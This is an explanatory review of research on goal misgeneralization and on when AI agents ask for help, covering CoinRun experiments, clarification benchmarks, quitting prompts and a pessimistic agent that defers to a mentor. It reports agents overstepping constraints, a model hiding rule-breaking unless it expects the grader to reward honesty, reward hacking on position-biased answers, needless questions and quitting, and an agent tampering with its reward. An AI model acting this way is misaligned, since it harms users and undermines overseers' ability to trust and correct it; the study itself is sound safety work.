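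The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers don't fully support it. The feature policy was learned, so it may have failed to use information that the features contained. If asking near ledges earned most of the available reward, the policy may have stopped improving at that point. It would then have made the same kind of mistake as the agent it was meant to help, relying on an easy cue that often appears with the coin. The image policy weakens this objection, because it trained on the same levels and did find the coin. At the very least, the coin was harder to extract from the features than from the pixels.

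The percentages are also a little awkward for the claim that the features contain nothing about the coin. If that were true, and frames with and without a coin were otherwise alike, the feature policy should have asked for help equally often in both cases. It asked more than twice as often when the coin was absent (13.4% against 6.1%). The two sets of frames probably differed in other ways, such as how many ledges they contained, but then the gap reflects those differences and is weak evidence either way about the coin. A cleaner test would take a single frame, paint out the coin and measure whether the features change.

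Earlier results are mixed on whether an agent's features represent the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the coin made no discernible difference to a critic that shared most of its network with the actor, but that seeing the coin slightly affected how often their agents reached it. Those agents were trained separately, so the results may not apply here. The features may still have contained a signal about the coin that was too weak for the asking policy or the triggers to use.

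Trinh and colleagues go further and blame PPO, which they say fails to capture parts of the environment that are not immediately relevant to reward. But Mini and colleagues found that some channels in a maze network tracked the cheese. That network had trained on levels where the cheese's position varied, so tracking it helped to earn reward. In CoinRun, the wall alone was enough to locate the coin. The training levels therefore seem a more likely cause than the algorithm.

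The image-based novelty detector did no better than asking at random, even though the coin was in its input, presumably because so few pixels hardly affected its score. The same difficulty applies to theoretical work such as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026). The agent in that paper transfers knowledge between similar states, so it needs a similarity measure that captures the differences that matter.

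### When the mentor keeps control

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues followed this up in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From an Expert* (2026). The paper is under submission and not publicly available, so its results are known from an account by Plaut, one of its authors, in the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

The main change was that once the agent asks for help, the mentor keeps control until the end of the level. Plaut's reason is that in high-stakes work the mentor should take over whenever there is substantial uncertainty.

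This also gives a simple baseline. Suppose the agent decides at the start of each level, with probability $p$, to hand the whole level to the mentor. If $G_m$ is the mentor's average return and $G_a$ the agent's, the expected return is

$$G(p)=p\,G_m+(1-p)\,G_a$$

which is a straight line between the two. A trigger is informative if its curve lies above the line.

Two simple rules did best. MaxProb asks for help when the policy's largest action probability falls below a threshold, and the rule Plaut calls Heuristic asks with a fixed small probability $q$ on every step. Neither an ensemble nor the Deep SVDD detectors beat the straight line. The ensemble would be expected to fail if its members had all learned to run right, but Plaut does not report whether they had.

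Heuristic ignores the screen completely, so it may seem odd that it beats another form of random asking. The difference is that it gets another chance to ask on every step. The probability that it has asked by step $t$ is

$$1-(1-q)^t$$

which makes it a kind of timer. Here is an invented example. Suppose the agent finds the coin by step 50 in 80% of levels, and in the other 20% it gets stuck at the wall until step 500. With $q=0.002$, it asks in about 10% of the levels it would have finished anyway and in about 63% of those where it gets stuck. Overall it asks in about 20% of levels. Deciding at the start of the level at the same overall rate would bring the mentor into only 20% of the stuck levels.

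Plaut's reasoning for the rule is roughly that if the agent has been working on a level for a while without solving it, it should probably ask for help. Being stuck is a good sign that something is wrong, and the agent can notice that it is stuck without having any concept of a coin.

But this works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun, as Plaut acknowledges. The level continues, and the mentor can walk back and get the coin. If reaching the wall killed the agent at step 60 in the invented example, an agent following the rule would ask for help in about 11% of the levels that go wrong and 10% of those that go right, so the rule would lose nearly all of its advantage. Plaut suggests modifying the game in this way, so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal.

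The new handover probably also explains why MaxProb did well here when action-based triggers had done badly before. A request at the far wall is nearly useless if the mentor gets only one step, but almost as good as an early request if the mentor gets the rest of the level and nothing irreversible has happened. Results could therefore have improved even if the trigger was no better at detecting the misplaced coin.

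The average returns in Plaut's plot run from roughly 8.2 to 9.6. If the coin is worth 10 points, as in the original game, even the agent without help must have collected it in about four levels out of five, presumably because the coin often lay on its path. The triggers could therefore improve the outcome in only about a fifth of the levels. Plaut describes their success as moderate at best, and suspects that standard novelty detectors struggle because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than the ones their designers usually test.

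Robotics has a close parallel to the timer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) divides robot failures into erratic behaviour and behaviour that is consistent over time but makes no progress on the task. Each type has its own detector, and the robot stops if either raises a warning. The detector for erratic behaviour has to be fast, because a flailing arm can knock things over. An agent standing at the CoinRun wall would fall into the second category, but an agent on its way there fits neither, because it moves consistently and appears to be making good progress. A progress detector could catch it only by measuring progress towards the coin, so the detector's designer would already have to know that the coin was the goal.

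### A benchmark where the skill fails

CoinRun is only one game, and it may be unusually hard for novelty detectors. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to ask for help across 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven Procgen games and five simulated robot tasks such as stacking blocks. The agent, which the paper calls the novice, had no contact with the expert before the test. A later version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), describes this as learning to collaborate "in an unsupervised manner".

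The benchmark puts a price on help. Let $\bar G$ be the expert's average return in the test environment and $\bar L$ the average length of its episodes, so that $\bar R=\bar G/\bar L$ is roughly what the expert earns per step. A step on which the expert acts then scores

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns 9.5 points in 95 steps, $\bar R$ is 0.1, and at $\alpha=0.5$ each request costs 0.05 points. At $\alpha=1$, leaving everything to the expert earns about nothing on average. Danesh and colleagues scored each method at several values of $\alpha$ and took the area under the resulting curve, so that no single price decided the ranking.

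No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random asking, with its rate tuned beforehand, again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Triggers based on the policy's outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19.

Danesh and colleagues also trained asking policies on the test environments with the expert available, much as in the skyline experiment. In 15 of the 19 environments, giving these policies the raw observation worked better than relying on the novice's features or action probabilities alone. They infer that a novice trained only to act by itself does not learn uncertainty information that is both helpful and easy to extract. This supports a weaker version of the claim about the missing coin, that an agent's features can be a poor basis for asking for help even when its goal has not misgeneralized.

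The benchmark includes CoinRun, but it changes the difficulty of the levels between training and testing and does not move the coin to a new part of the level. Running to the wall is still a good way to get the coin, so a novice that fails has most likely met a jump or an enemy it can't handle. This version of CoinRun therefore mainly tests lost capability. Action-based triggers would probably work better here than in levels where the coin moves, since a policy may well be uncertain which action to take before a jump it can't make, but has no reason to be uncertain when running past a coin.

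Experimenters can tell which of the two failures has occurred by scoring the agent on the proxy goal as well as the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* did this for its own agents, using the proxy goal only in evaluation and not in training. It also measured performance on levels where the two goals agree. An agent that does badly on the intended goal has kept its skills if it does well on the other two measures, and has lost them if it does badly on those too.

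The benchmark's method for tuning thresholds also assumes that the novice's problem is lost capability. The expert and the test levels are unavailable before the test, so Danesh and colleagues tune the threshold with stand-ins. The fully trained novice acts as the expert, and a weaker copy acts as the novice. In the Procgen games, the weaker copy gets half as much training. Both play the training levels, and the threshold that works best there is used in the test.

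To check the rehearsal, they replaced it with tuning under the true test conditions. This made little difference in most environments, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions. The rehearsal there was therefore a poor guide to the test, even with a change in difficulty.

The rehearsal would have a more basic problem if the coin were moved. The weakened copy and its substitute expert would both have trained on levels with the coin at the wall, so they would differ in skill but head for the same place. The rehearsal would therefore favour thresholds that catch clumsy play. To rehearse for a wrong goal, the designers would need a substitute expert that heads somewhere else, and to build one, they would first have to guess which other goals were consistent with their training levels.

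## When following or asking is itself learned wrongly

Trinh and colleagues added their triggers to an agent that was already trained. Designers could instead teach an agent during training when to follow someone who knows better and when to ask. But the agent would learn this from examples, which can underspecify deference just as they can underspecify a goal.

### A partner that is always right

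Shah and colleagues report a case of this that nobody designed. An agent in a simulated 3D world with obstacles has to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It earns a reward for visiting the right next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. In training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent didn't have to find the order by trial and error. The expert could disappear partway through an episode, so the agent learned to follow it, remember the order and continue alone.

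"Visit the spheres in the right order" and "go where the partner goes" called for the same moves whenever the expert was present. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits and never on following as such. (Training did include a side task of predicting the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.)

After training, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent kept following and scored far worse than a random policy. An agent that stands still or wanders usually scores 0 or 1 in this world, but one that navigates well behind an anti-expert accumulates penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck near the top of the map.

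Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one received its past reward as an input, so it could observe the penalties, which were strong evidence that its partner was unreliable. Suppose an agent starts out 99.9% sure that its partner is reliable. Following a reliable partner leads to a penalty at one sphere in 1,000, because of the agent's own slips, and following an unreliable one does so at nine spheres in ten. One penalty makes the odds that the partner is reliable about even, and a second makes them about 800 to 1 against.

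The trained agent did not make this update. It had probably never needed to, because an agent that follows an expert well rarely receives a penalty while doing so. A policy that ignored penalties whenever a partner was present would have lost almost no reward in training. The agent's developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns to be selective about whom it follows.

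The CoinRun experiments could not reveal this failure because their mentor had learned to go to the coin. An agent that learned to defer to such a mentor would never have needed to distinguish the mentor's advice from the goal behind it.

### Asking when nothing is unknown

An agent can learn deference wrongly by trusting a partner too much. It can also learn to ask unnecessary questions, as Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, did. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher a prompt describing a computer that evaluates expressions such as $x+y-3$ and asks for the values of any unknown variables before giving the answer. Ten worked examples followed, each with exactly two unknowns.

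They then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each case. Gopher generally asked for the right number of values when there were one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. When told to evaluate $6+2$, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied "6".

The examples fitted two rules equally well: ask for each value you lack, or ask at least one question before answering. The rules differ only when an expression has no unknowns, so if Gopher had been tested only with one and three unknowns, it would have seemed to have learned the right rule. The written description at the top of the prompt favoured the first rule, but the pattern in the examples evidently had more influence.

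A redundant question about arithmetic wastes a few seconds. The case matters more for how researchers measure deference, because if they counted questions, they would credit Gopher with caution here.

### Has a language model misgeneralized a goal?

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports knowing of no demonstration of goal misgeneralization outside video games, and lists language models as a topic for future work. Shah and colleagues, however, count the language model Gopher as a demonstration. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022), Shah, Krakovna and colleagues claim that the failure can occur in any learning system, including a language model that learns from a few examples in its prompt.

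Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Shah and colleagues require that a system be able to do the intended task in the new situation but behave consistently with some other goal. They don't require reinforcement learning or an internal representation of a goal. Gopher qualifies because it could add 6 and 2. Langosco and colleagues use a narrower definition that covers only reinforcement learning. It might also class Gopher as a device rather than an agent, since "print a question, then an answer" is a very short rule. Ten examples in a prompt also leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they are a weak stand-in for training.

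Shah and colleagues were unsure whether a second language model, InstructGPT, showed goal misgeneralization. Its developers had used people's preferences to train it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions, where being informative never conflicted with being harmless. But its developers had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the advice may instead have come from faulty feedback that rewarded such answers.

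Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran an experiment much closer to the coin game in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school maths problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train language models on versions where the correct answer was always option A. Every reward in training was correct. They then tested the models with the answers shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The same model trained on shuffled answers got 82% right.

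Many of the models could still do the maths. Mishra and colleagues looked for answers in which the written reasoning supported the correct option but the model chose a wrong one, usually A. For Qwen2.5 3B, a language model judge found this in 66% of test items, while a simpler check that extracted the final number found it in 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. Both checks found almost none when the same model had trained on shuffled answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the shortcut and kept their high accuracy.

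"Choose A" may not count as a goal. Shah and colleagues wanted their examples to involve a non-trivial task that the system does nearly perfectly, and choosing A takes no skill. One could reasonably describe these models as good at maths with a broken last step. Even so, Mishra and colleagues used correct rewards, changed the models' parameters, and left much of their ability intact. The claim that goal misgeneralization appears only in video games now depends on a strict reading of "goal".

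The habit also spread to other subjects and persisted through further training. On 50 questions outside the training set, in subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 27% of the time before training and 77% after. Two runs of that model still chose A on about 84% of these questions after 200 more training steps with shuffled maths answers.

The mismatch between the model's reasoning and its choice is the most useful part of this result for designing agents that ask for help. The CoinRun agent gave no comparable sign as it passed the coin. Here, a monitor could compare the number in the reasoning with the option chosen and call for help when they differ, without knowing which of the two the designers wanted. Mishra and colleagues did not test such a monitor, and it would fail for any model whose reasoning had shifted to justify choosing A.

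#### What training does to the rival policy

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused such a failure. They trained a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The model started out using each character about half the time. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, it always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but its accuracy on the same kind of question labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero because it refused them all.

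Someone who saw only the refusals might mistake them for caution or a lack of ability, although only the label caused them. Barzdukas and colleagues say that their construction may not resemble natural failures. It shows that such a failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how common the failure is.

Their theory has a consequence for agents that are supposed to keep a rival goal in mind. Treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$, where policy $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ in training. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward of the whole mixture. If the weights come from a softmax and training follows the gradient of reward, then two policies $i$ and $j$ that both earn the highest reward $r^*$ obey

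$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j}=(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r)$$

Whichever of the two policies starts with more weight extends its lead as long as the mixture contains a worse policy. Suppose a wall-seeker starts with 20% of the weight, a coin-seeker with 10%, and a policy that never scores with 70%. By the time the policy that never scores has fallen to 10%, the wall-seeker has about 75% and the coin-seeker 15%. The wall-seeker's weight has gone from twice the coin-seeker's to five times, although both earned the same reward throughout.

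A Bayesian learner in the same position would have kept the odds at 2 to 1. So in the idealised mixture, reward training can eliminate a rival goal even when the data gave no evidence against it. This also removes the disagreement that might have prompted the agent to ask a question. The experiment with Alice and Bob didn't test a tie, because one character earned more than the other.

#### Admitting failure for the grader

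In training, "do what the developers want" can also coincide with "do what the grader rewards". In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the second goal at several points in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders prefer a certain feature and an opposing authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour measures how far the model follows the grader's preferences over the authority's. This difference tended to grow over the run.

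In some of the tests, the model couldn't complete the task without breaking a rule, and it could either admit this or break the rule secretly. Late in training, its honesty depended much more on which choice it believed the grader rewarded. Admitting that you can't proceed is close to asking for help, and a model might learn to do it only when it expects to be graded. This evidence is related to goal misgeneralization but isn't a clean case of it, because the grader in the original training may have been imperfect.

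### When the instructions leave something out

Current language-model agents work with files, web services and other software, often from incomplete instructions. Incomplete instructions are a different problem from ambiguous training data. A model can have learned the right goal, such as doing what the user wants, and still lack information about what a particular user wants. A model can also receive complete instructions and pursue a proxy goal anyway.

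Tests with incomplete instructions therefore can't detect goal misgeneralization. They can show what habits of asking for help a model has learned. The conditions are fairly easy, since the gap is often visible in text the model can read, so a model that doesn't ask even then is unlikely to ask when the gap was in its training data. But asking in these tests doesn't mean a model will ask in that harder case, because a model with a wrong goal may find nothing missing from its instructions.

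In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that each task's goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. The constraints are mainly rules about permitted actions and access, such as which files are off limits. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of tasks and kept to the constraints in 98.7% of runs.

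| What was wrong with the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 percentage points but compliance by 73.0, averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions. The agents mostly finished the task anyway, often after opening material they should have left alone.

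The last row is a harsh test because Huang and colleagues scored agents against the full set of rules even though nobody had told them the rules, and an agent can hardly ask about a restriction it has no reason to suspect. The row above it is more informative because the instructions mentioned restrictions but left their scope unclear, and agents still asked in only 5.8% of runs.

An agent with a missing goal tends to stop because it doesn't know what to produce, whereas a missing constraint leaves it with one less obstacle. The agents asked most where they were likely to get stuck and least where they were likely to do harm, much as the action-based triggers in CoinRun fired at the wall but not beside the coin.

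Agents that got stuck didn't reliably ask for clarification either. One pairing of model and harness had 112 runs with a missing goal in which it stayed within the rules but didn't finish the task, and it asked for clarification in 55 of them. The harness also mattered a good deal, with agents asking in 26.6% of the underspecified runs in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. The rate of success, defined as finishing within the constraints, rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. It rose only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because so few agents had asked.

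In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from tasks in three existing benchmarks and gave five models, all since superseded, a tool for questioning a simulated user who could supply the missing details. The models asked questions in 0% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model and the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, asked in 73% of attempts on a tool-use benchmark but in only 11% on a software-repair benchmark.

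Getting answers helped, but usually recovered only part of the performance lost when details were missing. Pu and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the tool-use tasks with full instructions, 47% with details missing, and 78% with details missing but questions allowed. GPT-5.2 asked more often than any other model, and a language model judged its questions excessive in 38% of the attempts in which it asked any. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too little than too much, doing so in 31% of the attempts in which it asked any questions.

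Agents seem to handle deleted constraints much better in Pu and colleagues' benchmark than in AM-Bench. When a constraint was missing from the tool-use tasks, being able to ask raised Opus 4.5's success by about 41 points. But "constraint" means different things in the two benchmarks. In Pu and colleagues' tasks, it is often a threshold or filter that the agent needs to get the right answer, such as the definition of a "top" customer, whereas in AM-Bench an agent can usually produce the right output without knowing the constraint.

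Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording can be worse than an omission. A phrase such as "the file" often led agents to assume confidently that they knew which file was meant, whereas omitting the phrase might have let them see that something was missing. The AM-Bench results for goals fit this, since agents asked more than twice as often about a missing goal as about an ambiguous one.

Prompts can easily change a model's threshold for asking. Across 300 attempts, Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions by default, 266 when the prompt described the user as waiting to help, and 124 when it described the user as a busy executive. Asking also helped the model less in the executive condition. These prompts changed how readily the model interrupted the user, but it still had to notice for itself what was missing.

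### Telling an agent to quit

An agent with no mentor to ask can still stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks involving things such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Each task contained a harmless but incomplete instruction and a way for a careless agent to do damage. A language model gave each run separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

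Telling agents that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. A stronger prompt told them that they must quit if, for example, they couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. It raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks under the stronger prompt, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly.

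It is less clear that the models quit the right tasks. An agent that takes no risky action scores 3 for safety, so any quitting raises the average. Suppose a coin toss had ended 72% of Claude 4 Sonnet's tasks before the first action and left the rest as they were. The expected score would be

$$0.72\times 3+0.28\times 1.01\approx 2.44$$

which is higher than the model's actual score. For GPT-5, which quit 12% of tasks, the same calculation gives 1.93 against an actual 2.11, so it either chose well when to quit or took more care in the tasks it continued. Random quitting would presumably cost more helpfulness, and Claude 4 Sonnet lost almost none, which is some evidence that it gave up mainly on tasks it would have handled badly. But every task had a trap in it. A model that had learned to quit whenever a prompt mentioned quitting would have looked prudent, just as Gopher did as long as there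 was something to ask about.

One of the examples shows that an agent can notice a problem and still not change what it does. A user asked an agent to move all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the weaker prompt, the agent recognised the ambiguity and sent the money to the first address anyway. With the stronger prompt, it stopped and asked which address to use.

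## A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

Proving when an agent will ask for help is easier if the agent has an explicit list of hypotheses, which a trained network lacks. Cohen and Hutter (2020) study an idealised agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It assigns a probability to every hypothesis about its world, plans for the worst of the likely ones, and sometimes lets a mentor act in its place. It would need far too much computation to run, except with very simple hypotheses, but it shows what asking for help can achieve when the agent has never discarded the rival goal.

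### How the agent decides

A world-model is a hypothesis about how the environment behaves. It assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the agent's next action. "The coin gives the reward" and "the wall gives the reward" could each be part of a world-model. The agent starts with a countable set $\mathcal{M}$ of world-models, which may be infinite. Each world-model $\nu$ has a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights add up to 1. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' theorem after every step.

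At each step the agent keeps world-models in order of current weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$, a fixed number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. It always keeps a model with a weight above $1-\beta$, because all the others together weigh less than $\beta$. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with $\beta=0.95$ "95% pessimistic".

The agent then looks for a plan that does reasonably well in every model it has kept. Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from now on if $\nu$ is true, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's worst case is its lowest value among the kept models $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst case is best. That policy has the value

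$$Y=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}} V_\nu^{\pi}$$

An agent that did only this would rarely try anything new, since new things tend to have a bad worst case. The mentor makes up for that. The agent keeps a second countable set of hypotheses, this time about the mentor's policy, and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights, and works out $X$, the value of acting like that mentor in that world. It also draws a positive random number $Z$. The mentor chooses the action for this step if

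$$X>Y+Z\quad\text{or}\quad Y=0$$

So the agent asks more often when it thinks the mentor has a good chance of doing much better than its own cautious plan. The second condition applies when every plan available to the agent might earn nothing.

### Guarantees in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy ends up at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The main reason is that either a world-model's predictions come to agree with what happens or its weight shrinks towards zero. Eventually, all the models the agent keeps predict nearly the same future for its chosen policy, so it loses almost no value by planning for the worst of them. Occasional requests for help let the agent see how much reward the mentor's policy would get.

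These results require the true world to be in $\mathcal{M}$ and the mentor's true policy to be among the mentor-models. Every reward the agent actually receives must also exceed some small positive amount. Otherwise the agent could keep treating a reward of zero as possible and keep asking for help forever.

The results also cover only the limit, not how many requests or mistakes come first. Cohen and Hutter note that no algorithm can bound its total losses in every environment, because some environments contain traps the agent can't escape. The results don't guarantee that the agent ever identifies the right goal, either. In ordinary CoinRun levels, the wall model and the coin model both keep their weight, and the agent stops asking for help because the same actions are best under both.

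### One coin and two hypotheses

A simplified example shows what happens when the models disagree. Suppose the agent has met only ordinary levels and now sees a coin on a ledge. It has two world-models left. Model A, with a weight of 0.6, rewards reaching the wall, and model B, with a weight of 0.4, rewards touching the coin. The path splits at the ledge, and the agent can't turn back after choosing a branch. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.1.

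With $\beta=0.5$, model A passes the threshold by itself, so the agent leaves B out of its planning. Going to the wall is worth 1 in A, so $Y=1$. Since $X$ can't exceed 1 and $Z$ is positive, the agent never asks. It runs to the wall just as the trained agents did, even though it still gives the coin a probability of 0.4.

With $\beta=0.95$, the agent keeps both models. Each branch is worth only 0.1 in one of them, so $Y=0.1$. Suppose the mentor-models have the same weights, 0.6 for a mentor who goes to the wall and 0.4 for one who goes to the coin. The agent draws a matching pair, such as a coin-seeking mentor in a coin-rewarding world, with probability $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. In that case $X=1$, and the agent asks for help when $Z$ is below 0.9. If $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2, this happens with probability 0.45. With a mismatched pair, $X=0.1$ and the agent never asks. The agent therefore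 asks with probability $0.52\times0.45$, or about 0.23, on each step.

The agent can foresee the choice, so it also asks at this rate on the way to the ledge. If the approach takes ten steps, there is a 93% chance that it asks at least once. Each time, the mentor runs right, as both mentor-models predicted, so the weights don't change. When the agent reaches the ledge, it still has a 23% chance of asking.

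If the agent does ask there, the mentor heads for the coin, and the reward that follows refutes model A. The mentor's move can't refute it, because the agent updates its world-models only on observations and rewards. The design doesn't assume that the mentor knows where the reward comes from. If the agent reached a second ledge before the first reward arrived, it would be sure that this mentor goes for coins but would still give the wall a weight of 0.6. It would draw a matching pair with probability 0.4 and ask with probability 0.18, which is less often than before.

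In the other 77% of cases the agent doesn't ask for help at the ledge. Both branches have the same worst case, and the definition of the policy breaks ties arbitrarily, so the agent may well run to the wall. It also doesn't hold back in the hope of asking later, because $Y$ is the value of acting alone from now on. (Cohen and Hutter consider only deterministic policies here. An agent that could choose its branch with a fair coin would have a worst case of 0.55 and would ask about half as often.) The low reward at the wall then refutes model A, so this agent makes the mistake only once, whereas a network that has stopped learning repeats it in every level. This is a real advantage in a game, but it doesn't help if the first mistake is fatal.

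The rate of asking also depends on how bad the wrong choice is. With everything else unchanged and $\beta=0.95$:

| Value of the wrong choice | Chance of asking on each step |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 26% |
| 0 | 100% |

The agent asks less when a mistake does little harm, for instance because it could walk back from the wall and still collect the coin. This is sensible, and none of the triggers in the CoinRun experiments depended on how much harm a mistake would do. But the rate of asking jumps at the bottom of the table, from about a quarter of the time when the agent might lose nearly everything to every time when it might lose everything.

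The agent is stuck at the ledge because each branch is bad in one of the models. If some option is good in both, a pessimistic agent can act without a mentor despite the disagreement. In an informal appendix, Cohen and Hutter apply this to an agent that could tamper with its own reward. In one world-model the reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. Both models fit the observations as long as the operators enter honest ratings. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by trying to seize the keyboard, if only to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values the attempt at what it would earn in the second, presumably little, while useful work earns something in either. Cohen and Hutter say that they haven't settled the matter, and that reassuring arguments of this kind deserve more suspicion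 than worrying ones.

### Passing a coin for the first time

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result, the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem, concerns events that have never happened before. For any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the history and the agent's next action, if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, then with probability close to 1 the agent will never make $E$ happen for the first time. Either $E$ never happens, or it first happens on a step when the mentor chose the action. The designers don't have to describe $E$ to the agent, or even have thought of it.

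Let $E$ be the event of running past a coin without touching it, which never happened in the ordinary levels. Let $\mu$ be the true world-model, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. Until $E$ happens, both models predict everything equally well, so the ratio of their weights, $c_E=w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$, stays constant. The agent therefore can't rule out that $E$ leads to disaster, for the same reason that it couldn't rule out the wall.

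If $\mu_E$ is among the kept models, any policy that runs past the coin on the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value. If no such policy exists, $Y=0$ and the agent asks the mentor.

The proof also has to make sure that $\mu_E$ stays among the kept models. Its weight rises and falls with that of $\mu$, and even a true model can lose weight for a while, when chance outcomes happen to favour a false one. A standard inequality for such processes limits the damage. The chance that the weight of $\mu$ ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value, for example, is at most 1%. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is therefore at least

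$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The denominator is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. If that weight is one in ten thousand and $\beta=0.95$, the formula gives $1-500$, which guarantees nothing. To reach 99%, $\beta$ has to be 0.999999. An agent that starts by watching the mentor for a long time can use a lower $\beta$, because many false models lose their weight before it has to act.

The theorem applies to both branches. Touching a coin on a ledge has never happened before either, so there is a model in which it leads to zero reward forever. If $\beta$ is high enough to keep both of these models, each branch has a worst case of zero, and the agent is certain to ask unless some third option looks safe. The mentor then goes for the coin. So an agent with a rich set of hypotheses and a high $\beta$ reliably does what the agent with two hypotheses did 23% of the time. It can do this without suspecting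 that the coin is the goal, because it only needs to notice that something is about to happen for the first time.

If standing still looks safe, the agent may stay at the ledge instead. It still draws $X$ and $Z$ on every step, so it will probably ask the mentor for help soon, and it does nothing irreversible in the meantime.

This caution leads to many unnecessary requests for help. Every new level contains things that have never happened before, most of them harmless, and an agent with $\beta=0.999999$ will defer to the mentor on many of them. Each time the mentor goes ahead and nothing bad happens, the agent drops the models that predicted a disaster. The requests eventually become rare, but there is no bound on how long this takes.

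The guarantee also depends on $\mu_E$ being in the agent's set of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by letting $\mathcal{M}$ contain every world-model that a program can run within given limits on time and memory, and by restricting $E$ to events that a program can check within slightly tighter limits. In CoinRun, the models would need to be able to detect whether a coin is there. The features of Trinh and colleagues' agent apparently left out the coin. If world-models were built on such features, none could represent running past a coin as a disaster, and no value of $\beta$ would help.

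Choosing $\beta$ is also difficult, because the value that protects against $E$ depends on the prior weight of $\mu_E$, which designers can't calculate if they haven't thought of $E$. They can only set $\beta$ as high as is practical and rely on the dangerous events being simple enough to have a reasonable prior weight.

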